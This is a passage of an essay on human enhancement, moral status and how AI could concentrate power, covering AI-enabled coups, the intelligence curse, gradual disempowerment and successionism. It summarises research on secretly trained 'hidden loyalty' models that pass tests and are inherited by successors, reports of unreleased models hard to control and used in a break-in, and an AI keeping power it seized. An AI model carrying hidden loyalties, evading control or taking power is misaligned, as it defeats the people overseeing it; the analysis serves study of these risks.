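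It is unclear whether this lead is self-reinforcing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could train their models directly on feedback from users, and that revenue pays for further investment. But Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but so far new closed models have kept reopening it.

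These delays probably understate the gap that ordinary people face. Companies may have better models they have not released. Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. On one index, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one. Mozilla found that the best model a single server could run was ten points behind, and the best a single graphics chip could run was 23 points behind.

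### Would universal access be enough?

In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, James Hughes argued that governments should make safe enhancements available to everyone, for instance through public health care. Buchanan, with Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, proposed an international institute to help useful inventions spread faster. The institute could offer prizes for wide distribution. If a patent holder let an important invention spread too slowly, the institute could compensate the holder and allow others to make the invention.

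In the model, both proposals shorten the lag. Suppose an enhancement takes ten years to reach most people, and eight of those years are due to its price. If ability doubles every year, free access would cut the leaders' advantage from 1,024 to four. That would be an enormous improvement, but it would not make people equal. To keep the advantage below 1.5 times, the lag would have to be less than about 0.58 times the doubling time:

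| Doubling time | Longest acceptable lag |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 7 months |
| 5.5 months | 3 months |

A public health system could easily deliver an enhancement within twenty years, but delivering it within seven months would be very hard if it needed surgery. Covid vaccines were distributed unevenly even though governments set up an international program to share them. A year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than two-thirds in rich countries.

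Access also does little for people who cannot use it well. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* cites weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and a lack of skills as reasons some countries gain less from AI. It recommends cheap AI for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. Such tools could help people a great deal without bringing them closer to the leaders.

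Some enhancements are positional, meaning they benefit people mainly by putting them ahead of others. If a government paid to make everyone taller, for example, it would remove the advantage of being tall but give people almost nothing else for the money. Banning or taxing the enhancement would achieve the same equality more cheaply, if the government could enforce the ban or tax.

When progress is very fast, governments might do better to slow the leaders down than to speed everyone else up. They could require each new enhancement to be widely available before anyone sold the next one. This would lengthen the doubling time, but it would delay the benefits for everyone, and it would fail if the leaders could move to another country. It also wouldn't help people who didn't want to be enhanced, since they would never catch up.

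## Whether the unenhanced would keep equal standing

People who refused enhancement, or never got the chance, would begin with the same legal rights as everyone else. An augmented elite might take those rights away because it had the power to. Some philosophers have also suggested that the enhanced might be morally entitled to count for more than the unenhanced.

### A threshold or a scale

Moral status is how much a being's interests count, and which rights it has, for its own sake. A dog has some moral status, since kicking it for fun wrongs the dog as well as its owner. Most people think humans have more, and many philosophers explain the difference by what human minds can do.

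The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status as mainly a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. On one view, anyone whose mental capacities reach a certain threshold has full status, and greater capacities add nothing to it. On the rival view, status keeps rising with mental capacity.

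Both views rank people above mice, but they disagree about a superintelligence as far above us as we are above mice. If all beings above some threshold have equal moral status, the superintelligence would have the same rights as any person. But if status is a matter of degree, its status may exceed ours as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. For example, if a mouse scores 1, a human 1,000 and the superintelligence a million, saving the superintelligence would matter as much as saving 1,000 people.

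The scale is hard to accept because it ranks humans too, so a brilliant physicist would count for more than her slower brother. The threshold may exclude babies and people with severe intellectual disabilities. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses a widespread complaint that any line is arbitrary, because a being just below it differs so little from one just above.

The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends a model in which all sentient beings have the same moral status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests (described in Douglas 2012, *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*). Equal status may not protect humans much. If a superintelligence stood to lose a thousand years of rich experience and you stood to lose forty, a rescuer might still have to save the superintelligence.

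### Buchanan's doubt and Agar's answer

Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) defends a threshold view of moral status. He counts as a person anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable, and be held accountable. Moral status depends only on having this capacity, so enhancing it produces an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being.

The comparison with mice seems to support him. A mouse cannot make a promise, complain of unfair treatment or accept blame. An unenhanced person could do all three when dealing with a superintelligence, however clumsily, and it could understand the complaint.

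Buchanan also found it hard to say what a higher threshold would require. A being might memorize a library or do enormous sums in its head, but that would only make it a cleverer person. He acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination, but thought the idea would remain unconvincing until someone described the threshold. He had not changed his mind in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (Buchanan, 2012).

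The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks a moral status higher than that of persons is probable, and calls beings who have it post-persons in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012). He borrows a distinction between strong and weak thresholds from the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas. No improvement past a strong threshold changes status, while very large improvements past a weak threshold might, though moderate ones do not. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate class but moves a much better student up.

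| View of status | Two people of different intelligence | A being as far above us as we are above mice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong threshold | Equal | Our equal |
| Weak threshold | Equal | Could rank above us |
| Scale | Unequal | Ranks far above us |
| Interests only | Equal | Our equal, but its interests may outweigh ours |

Buchanan had also asked how anyone could have stronger protection than a person, whose basic rights nobody may violate. Agar answers with an argument from the philosopher Jeff McMahan that even persons are not absolutely inviolable. For example, it could be right to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 10,000 others, one might be allowed to kill a post-person only to save at least ten million.

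Agar thinks we should expect to fail if we try to describe the threshold for a moral status above that of persons. If crossing it requires a certain way of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could reason that way, and would already be a post-person. Agar would therefore defer to more intelligent minds, much as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He expects those minds to find a higher status because we already recognize three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and the capacity to reason has no upper limit.

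The existence of three levels of moral status is weak evidence for a fourth. English law holds children under ten not responsible for crimes, sends those from ten to seventeen to youth courts, and treats adults as fully responsible, but nobody infers that people who lived to 200 would reach a higher grade of responsibility. Deferring to post-persons about their own status is also riskier than deferring to mathematicians. A mathematician can explain a proof about 0.999… and gains nothing if you accept it, whereas post-persons would be judging their own case by reasoning that, on Agar's account, we could not follow.

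### Would it be wrong to create them?

Agar argues against creating post-persons. He assumes that they would treat everyone exactly as morality requires, but thinks ordinary people would suffer anyway.

Researchers today may not kill a healthy person in an experiment, even to find a cure that would benefit millions. Agar considers two explanations: that the victim can reason, and that nobody ranks above the victim. Only the second would stop being true once post-persons arrived. He prefers this explanation because people think it acceptable to experiment on rhesus monkeys for the sake of humans. Post-persons descended from humans might find us equally good models of their diseases. Their victims could justly complain only about whoever had created the post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should avoid the risk.

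Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Agar's evidence is how humans treat animals, which is often unjust. A fair comparison would be with a world where people did to monkeys only what morality allows, which might include compensating them generously.

Douglas also imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has animals but no people. People would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich lives themselves, so adding them isn't clearly wrong. Post-persons might have even richer lives, and anyone who became one would be better protected than before. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar favors ordinary persons.

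The objection about injustice is strong. The argument from the godlike observer is less persuasive, because the observer has nothing to lose. Humans deciding whether to create post-persons would be in the position of the animals, and people don't normally have to make themselves liable to be killed so that somebody else can have a richer life.

Agar's explanation based on rank also seems weaker than his other one. Someone who refuses to die in an experiment objects that it is her life and she has not consented, and that objection would be just as good if more intelligent beings existed.

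### Wikler on competence

People can lose rights without losing any moral status. For example, a court appoints a guardian for a man with severe dementia because his interests matter. In a 2009 chapter, the philosopher Daniel Wikler used this practice to argue that equal status might not protect the rights of the unenhanced. *Future Incompetence*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the chapter at length.

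Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem dull on a farm but become incompetent when they move to a city. Their minds have not changed, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Society then restricts their choices to protect them from serious harm. If enhanced people arranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults could become incompetent in the same way. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would then be entitled to take away ordinary adults' rights, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers yes.

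His argument is convincing for some decisions. Suppose pension contracts grew to four million words because enhanced customers could read one in a single sitting. At 250 words a minute, an unenhanced customer would need about 267 hours. If unenhanced people kept signing away their savings, a government would have good reason to stop them from signing such contracts without help.

The argument is much less convincing as a case for general guardianship. Under England's Mental Capacity Act of 2005, a person has capacity if they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Officials must judge each decision separately and offer practical help first, and an unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. An enhanced government that followed these rules would have to start by providing a short summary of the contract. Similarly, few patients could follow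 the research behind an operation, but the surgeon explains the main risks and the patient decides.

The enhanced would also have created the danger themselves. A city that removed its wheelchair ramps could hardly cite the danger of its stairs as a reason to keep wheelchair users at home. But a majority that found accommodation expensive might prefer guardianship.

Dwyer (2025) notes in *Clarifying Parens Patriae* that legal systems already treat a third of all people as unable to govern their own lives, counting children and people with incapacitating mental conditions. He also reports that theorists have increasingly challenged this and urged more respect for what these people want. Unlike most children, unenhanced adults under similar restrictions would never outgrow them.

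*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* uses classical liberalism to answer Wikler. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for the latter's own good, but argues that this does not entitle the enhanced to do the same to the unenhanced.

Wikler's argument would be most dangerous if applied to the vote. An enhanced majority might say, accurately, that ordinary voters did not understand its policies. But people also use the vote to dismiss rulers who treat them badly. Without it, they would have to rely on their guardians' good intentions, which is domination even if the intentions are good. Hanson suggests asking anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies running other people's lives whether they would let people with greatly enhanced minds run theirs.

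### Fukuyama and Bostrom on dignity

In a 2004 essay, Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a belief in a shared human essence that matters far more than differences in color, beauty or intelligence. Extending those rights to women and black people took long political struggles. He asked what rights some people would claim over those left behind if they altered their own essence, a worry that applies even if their claims are unjustified.

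Nick Bostrom, then an Oxford philosopher and a leading transhumanist, replied the same year. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, found three assumptions in this argument:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only individuals who have it have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. Enhancement would remove it.

Bostrom doubts the first assumption, that there is a fixed human essence, because the human gene pool is always changing. Against the second, that only beings with this essence have moral status, he imagines a conscious visitor from space who can tell right from wrong. The visitor would surely have moral status without being human. One could define the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, but then the third assumption, that enhancement would remove the essence, fails because a longer life and a better memory do not take that capacity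 away. *Humanism for personhood*, published by the transhumanist think tank IEET, goes further and demands rights for every person, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine".

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially the right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different amounts. Posthumans might have more excellence than any human but the same moral status. Bostrom also argues that new beings can gain status without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people.

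In those cases, though, people who already had full status admitted others. Humans might admit posthumans in the same way, but posthumans might later decide whether humans should keep their full status.

Bostrom seems right about what equal rights should rest on, but Fukuyama is also predicting what people will believe. Slaves had the same moral status as their owners, but that did not free them. Post-persons with a higher moral status than ours could still choose to treat us as equals. Resolving the dispute over moral status would let us judge whether the unenhanced had a just complaint, but not predict whether anyone would listen to it.

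Bostrom relies on institutions to protect the unenhanced, as laws already protect weak people from strong ones. He points out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth but don't. He also expects enhanced and unenhanced people to overlap in ability, with no clear line between the two groups.

Height is a reassuring example partly because every tall person belongs to some other minority and so has a reason to want minorities protected. People who were superior in nearly everything would have less reason to want this. Bostrom separately considers the case of a few beings that could take over the planet, and says that whoever creates such a being must make sure it has "humane inclinations". The argument about an augmented elite is most concerned with this case.

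### What could restrain the enhanced

Vinge recalled a rule for such cases from I. J. Good, the Meta-Golden Rule, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find a source, so Good's own wording is unknown. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

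Ordinary reciprocity works because the person you cheat today can cheat you tomorrow, but a mouse can't retaliate. The Meta-Golden Rule could still pay if the enhanced expected to meet their own superiors. Let c be the cost of treating inferiors well, b the benefit of good treatment by a superior, and p the chance that a superior will appear and repay you for how you behaved. Kindness pays if

pb > c

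If good treatment by a smarter generation is worth 100 times what a generation gives up by being kind to less intelligent people, a chance above 1 percent that kindness will earn that treatment is reason enough to be kind. Early in an intelligence explosion, each generation might expect to meet a smarter one soon. But the smarter generation would have to know how its predecessors had behaved and care about it, and a generation that expected no successors would have no such reason to be kind.

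Vinge suggested that if humans followed the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The evidence so far is poor, since humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which spend their lives in cramped sheds.

The enhanced also have a more ordinary reason to cooperate and show restraint, as long as they gain from other people's work. If they stopped gaining, the unenhanced might be in the position of creatures imagined by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who were rational and lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or make them feel their resentment. Hume wrote that humanity would require us to treat such creatures gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice. Buchanan would disagree, since in his view creatures who can reason and hold others accountable have full status whether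 or not anyone fears them, but in practice the unenhanced might still have to rely on gentle treatment.

Another proposal is to improve people's morals along with their intellects. Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that humans can now wipe out life on Earth and that moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. They add that greater intelligence increases the danger because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. For example, a driver can kill ten people in seconds, but hardly any doctor could save ten that fast. They therefore want research into genetic and other biological ways to strengthen moral dispositions such as empathy and willingness to cooperate.

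They were replying to the philosopher John Harris, who thinks the only reliable methods of moral enhancement are upbringing, education and enhancements that improve thinking in general (*Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, 2010). He thinks targeting particular moral emotions is unlikely to work. If he is right, an elite might become somewhat morally better as it became more intelligent, but its members could also get better at justifying what they already wanted.

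Empathy is a doubtful target for moral enhancement because people feel more of it for those like themselves. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone often linked to trust, made Dutch men favor their own group. Other researchers have since questioned many oxytocin findings, but a treatment that did have this effect would make an elite kinder mainly to its own members. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* adds that people disagree about what counts as moral improvement, and that higher standards of praiseworthiness could leave the unenhanced behind. The unenhanced would then seem inferior in character as well as intelligence.

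The people who most needed moral enhancement might be the least willing to accept it, and nobody could force it on an elite that was already in control. Moral enhancement would therefore have to come before the increase in intelligence, or with it. A more moral elite would be more likely to respect everyone's rights if Buchanan is right that all persons have equal status, but even a perfectly moral elite might sacrifice the unenhanced if Agar is right that post-persons would outrank them.

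## Power through ownership of AI instead of augmentation

Agar's post-persons would have minds far beyond the human range. But people who own or command advanced AI might dominate everyone else while keeping ordinary minds and bodies, because they could use the AI's abilities as long as it obeyed them.

### Hughes's second thoughts about Agar

In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, Agar argued against four transhumanists, including Kurzweil, Bostrom and James Hughes. He thought human values depend on being human, so people have no reason to want abilities that would turn them into something else. He also expected radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from ours. Even if these beings meant well, everyone else would live under a power they could not understand, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

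Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, still considers Agar's argument weak against enhancing people, but now finds it strong against superintelligent machines and the "oligarchs" building them. He expects enhanced people to arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and pay for. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. Superintelligent machines would arrive all at once, and even their makers would not understand them. Hughes wants what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines, under which democratic states would decide whether machines with wills of their own may exist and give them legal standing only as they earn trust.

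He adds that billionaires are already posthumans of a kind, because money buys them surveillance, political influence and control of information. His main example is Elon Musk, who bought Twitter for $44 billion and later helped cut federal agencies, including some that regulated his own companies.

Hughes's contrast between enhanced people and machines is a little too sharp. A dementia implant is a mild case, and a company could send the same software update to a million implants overnight. His comparison with billionaires also leaves out important limits on a billionaire's power. That power can shrink quickly, and the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, refers to Musk as a "former trillionaire". It also depends largely on other people's cooperation, since lawyers have to argue the cases, engineers run the platform and courts enforce the property rights.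 An owner whose AI did all this work would be much harder to restrain.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, is mainly about the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power without needing many people to cooperate. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry them out, and enough people to keep working. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down much of the country, so he gave up after four days.

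Suppose a plot needs the help of n people, and each has a probability p of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004 percent chance of recruiting them all. One that needs 100 has a 37 percent chance, and one that needs ten has a 90 percent chance. Real people don't decide independently, because they watch what others do, and fear can keep a whole army obedient. But the calculation illustrates why replacing people with AI could help plotters so much. Copies of one AI model all have the same training, so a million of them don't provide a million separate chances of refusal. If the model complies, the plotters may have all the staff they need.

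Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could get that help:

- **Open loyalty:** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty:** Somebody at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them, while it appears to serve its users or the government. Ordinary tests could miss this if the model behaved normally until it was needed. Once AI trains its own successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
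- **Exclusive access:** A few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Under one set of proposals, companies would train their models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and governments would write the same rule into their contracts and policies. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and strict security would make it hard for even senior staff to tamper with a model. Companies would also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group had sole access to them.

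Each safeguard has difficulties. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and an AI that refuses illegal orders must decide between them. Sharing powerful AI more widely makes it easier for criminals to get.

A coup by AI alone is unlikely soon, because AI could not replace most soldiers and officials today and armies usually adopt new equipment slowly. A company with excellent software would also lack a police force. But a leader who already commands an army might need AI only to replace the people most likely to object.

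Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters could not easily use people to control the AI while it seized power for them. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are often overconfident.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

AI companies already have exclusive access to powerful models to some extent. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios on November 24, that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates to her. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release the strongest models safely, because the models have been hard to contain or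 control in internal tests. Some staff want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

The public has seen some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

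Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the gap, but the earlier formula for a lead, 2^(L/D), gives an idea of how it could grow. If the length of the tasks AI can complete continued to double every 5.5 months, and a company kept each new model to itself for a year, its staff could give AI tasks about 4.5 times as long as the public could, and about eight times as long as people who relied on open-weight models could.

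That would be a large commercial advantage, but probably not enough to take over a country. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other, so neither has a monopoly. And if these models are as hard to control as Mills's sources fear, a company couldn't rely on them to help it seize power.

The reason for holding the models back is more worrying. A company can keep a dangerous model from criminals by not releasing it, but its leaders then have a model that nobody else can use or examine. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. As a compromise, a company could keep the full model internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. This would share many of the benefits but leave most of the power with the company.

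In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei discusses the danger of people using AI to seize power. He argues that autocrats today need other people to carry out their orders, and most people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI could remove this restraint. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by other autocracies with large data centers. AI companies come fourth, since they have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

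Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-powered conquest. AI might learn to find hidden submarines, or a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda with no clear moment to retaliate. Other defenses would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He worries that self-improving AI would let the leader pull further ahead, and that even a stable balance between great powers would leave each free to repress its own people.

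He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and stop selling advanced chips to China, but also to ban using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

Much of this advice suits Anthropic, which supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies and has Chinese competitors. That is a reason to examine the advice carefully, though Amodei includes his own industry among the threats. His ranking also treats governments and companies separately, but a government with an army and a company with the best model could be much more dangerous together than either alone. He agrees that ties between them need limits.

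### The intelligence curse

Ordinary people could also lose power without anyone plotting against them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, much as Harari did, that governments look after people partly because they need them. They apply the same reasoning to companies, which have offered engineers free meals and laundry to attract them. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies would lose these reasons to treat people well.

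Drago and Laine draw an analogy to the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes on its people. Many such governments neglect education and health because they can get rich without a productive population. They similarly expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to invest in chips and power plants instead of people.

Drago and Laine think companies would replace their staff from the bottom up. A company might first stop hiring junior analysts because an AI does the same work for $10,000 a year. As the AI improved, the company would need fewer managers, and eventually the board might replace the chief executive too. Much of today's elite would lose its position along with everyone else. People who were already wealthy would keep a lasting advantage, because money could buy superhuman labor directly. They imagine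 people in the future explaining a family's power by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

Some readers took this mainly as a complaint about inequality. A note on an early version of one chapter, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, explains that the larger worry is that society would have less reason to care about humans at all.

The "curse" has not affected all oil countries equally. Norway has shared its oil wealth widely. Drago and Laine also quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies with similar resource income, a little over $8,000 a person. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

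Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Oman's sultan fought a serious rebellion until the mid-1970s, which gave him a reason to win people over. A government may therefore still provide hospitals for people it doesn't need as taxpayers if they can threaten it. Norwegians could do this more easily, by voting their government out. For the curse to take full effect, AI would have to reduce people's economic value and also weaken their political power, perhaps through automated police and armies.

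Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could also slow the process, and that some senior jobs depend on trust or prestige. A delay would give voters time to act while governments still need their taxes.

To prevent the curse, Drago and Laine want better defenses against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralize control. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Such AI preserves workers' bargaining power only while a person with AI does better than AI alone, which may not last. After that, people could still own AI and live on the income, but they could no longer bargain by threatening to strike.

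### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine mostly expect the owners of AI to stay in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the owners could lose control too, even if no AI ever rebelled.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence the economy, culture and government through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but that a more important influence comes from being needed. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody else wants her work. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and the economy would have less reason to produce what people want.

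Suppose the sole owner of an investment company insists on approving every major decision, and she loses clients to rivals that let AI decide in seconds. To keep the business, she has to let AI decide too, which leaves her in charge mainly in name. Governments face similar pressure if a rival's military or tax office works much faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist such pressure to lose their positions to people who don't.

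In the milder version of this future, people might be richer than today, thanks to investments or government payments, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the harsher version, businesses run by AI would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live. The paper says this could end in human extinction.

Government payments would protect people from poverty but could also make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing income from AI, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A country that limits AI could fall behind one that doesn't.

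Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements that push back. He compares people's expectations of AI to a bank run, in which a false rumor ruins a sound bank because depositors believe it. In what he calls a social singularity, fear of superintelligence could cause major conflict before any superintelligence exists. Torres similarly expects nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people to reject rule by AI, though the estimate is rhetorical and not based on a survey.

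Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, and that this makes the future harder to predict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Timing seems to matter most. The strike against Kapp worked because Germany could not run without its workers, whereas a strike in a fully automated country might go unnoticed.

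The argument also relies heavily on competition. A company or state with no serious rivals could accept the delays of human oversight, so its owners might keep control indefinitely. Giving many groups access to powerful AI makes a coup less likely, but it also adds competitors, which increases the pressure to let AI make the decisions. Rules that applied to every competitor would reduce that pressure, but they would need international agreement.

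| | Augmented elite | Owning elite | Machines in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of power** | Their own superior abilities | AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and employees for them | AI makes the decisions that run companies and governments |
| **What it depends on** | A large and lasting lead in augmentation, and a way to turn ability into power | AI that obeys its owners, and laws or weapons that protect their control | Competition that rewards handing decisions to AI, or AI that stops obeying |
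| **Who could check it** | The unaugmented majority, using its numbers, its institutions and its own AI | Rival owners, courts, voters, auditors, employees, and AI trained to refuse illegal orders | People, while the economy and the army still need them, and afterwards perhaps only other AI |

An elite that owns AI seems nearer than an augmented one. Brain implants help a few dozen patients move a cursor or speak, while AI already does valuable research for the companies that own it. The owners could later augment themselves, but this would not protect them from losing control to AI if human–machine hybrids cannot keep up with machines.

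### Do the warnings already serve an elite?

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence already helps a few people gain power. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls it "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look indispensable, which brings them investment and weakens demands for democratic control. Talk of superintelligence also draws attention away from people whom AI harms now, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by software.

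His best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the formal power to restrain him, but not enough people would cooperate with it.

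In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres made a related criticism, tracing the race to build AGI to seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, whose S stands for Singularitarianism. They linked these movements to eugenics and urged researchers to build special-purpose AI that engineers can test properly. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres adds that earlier eugenicists focused on particular groups of people, whereas the investor Peter Thiel wants technology to transform people's bodies and minds completely. According to the magazine Mindplex, Torres also objects that the movements give so much weight to trillions of possible posthumans that the suffering of people alive today looks trivial.

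A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills want their companies to stop training new models, which seems unlikely to attract investors. O'Sullivan complains that the promised date for human-level AI keeps slipping. This was fair for much of the last century, but recently forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. He also credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's obituary of von Neumann does not mention it. He does acknowledge that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control, which later helped with more practical policy.

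Some of that work was about the distribution of power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) includes the allocation of benefits and the decision-making process among its four main headings. But it also suggests that, to prevent a global catastrophe, it might be better to let one actor gain a decisive advantage and use it to stabilize the world. O'Sullivan fears this kind of reasoning, and the critics are more convincing when they attack such remedies than when they dismiss the danger.

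O'Sullivan favors giving citizens' assemblies real authority over controversial uses of AI, putting important computing resources under public or cooperative ownership, and making developers prove that a system is safe before they deploy it. These measures could also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. But a safety rule that applied only to public releases would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

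## Whether to merge with machines, give way to them or stay human

Stopping an elite from taking control would not settle what should come after present-day humans. Some hope humans will turn themselves into something greater, some would let machines take humanity's place, and others want people to stay roughly as they are.

### Becoming our own successors

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if people could have their most extravagant hopes, humans should become their own successors and treat kindly those who stayed unaltered. He expected some injustice, but thought the successors' knowledge of their roots would temper it.

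He also thought that anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep enlarging their mind, because a mind that never grew would repeat itself like a loop of tape after a few thousand years. The enlarged mind would still contain everything the original person had been.

"We expand how we think," Kurzweil said in Fortune. "That's the definition of humans." On this view, joining a brain to a computer continues what people began when they invented writing. But the definition is too broad to help anyone choose, because it would count an implant as human even if it sped up reasoning by removing the capacity for grief.

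In his 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that unless people merge with machines, they could become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that uploaded people would be a new species because they would have no bodies, never age and be able to share memories at will. If so, a complete merger would also end humanity in its present form. Torres expects the rich to keep everyone else out, but the main evidence given is billionaires' gated communities and bunkers.

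### Letting machines inherit the future

Successionists think people should let AI replace humanity, or help it do so. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the children of human minds. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". He didn't see this as a tragedy, because the machines would carry human culture to parts of the universe that human bodies can hardly reach.

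Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

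Sutton concludes that AI or augmented humans will inevitably take over and encourages people to consider seeing the AIs as offspring to be proud of.

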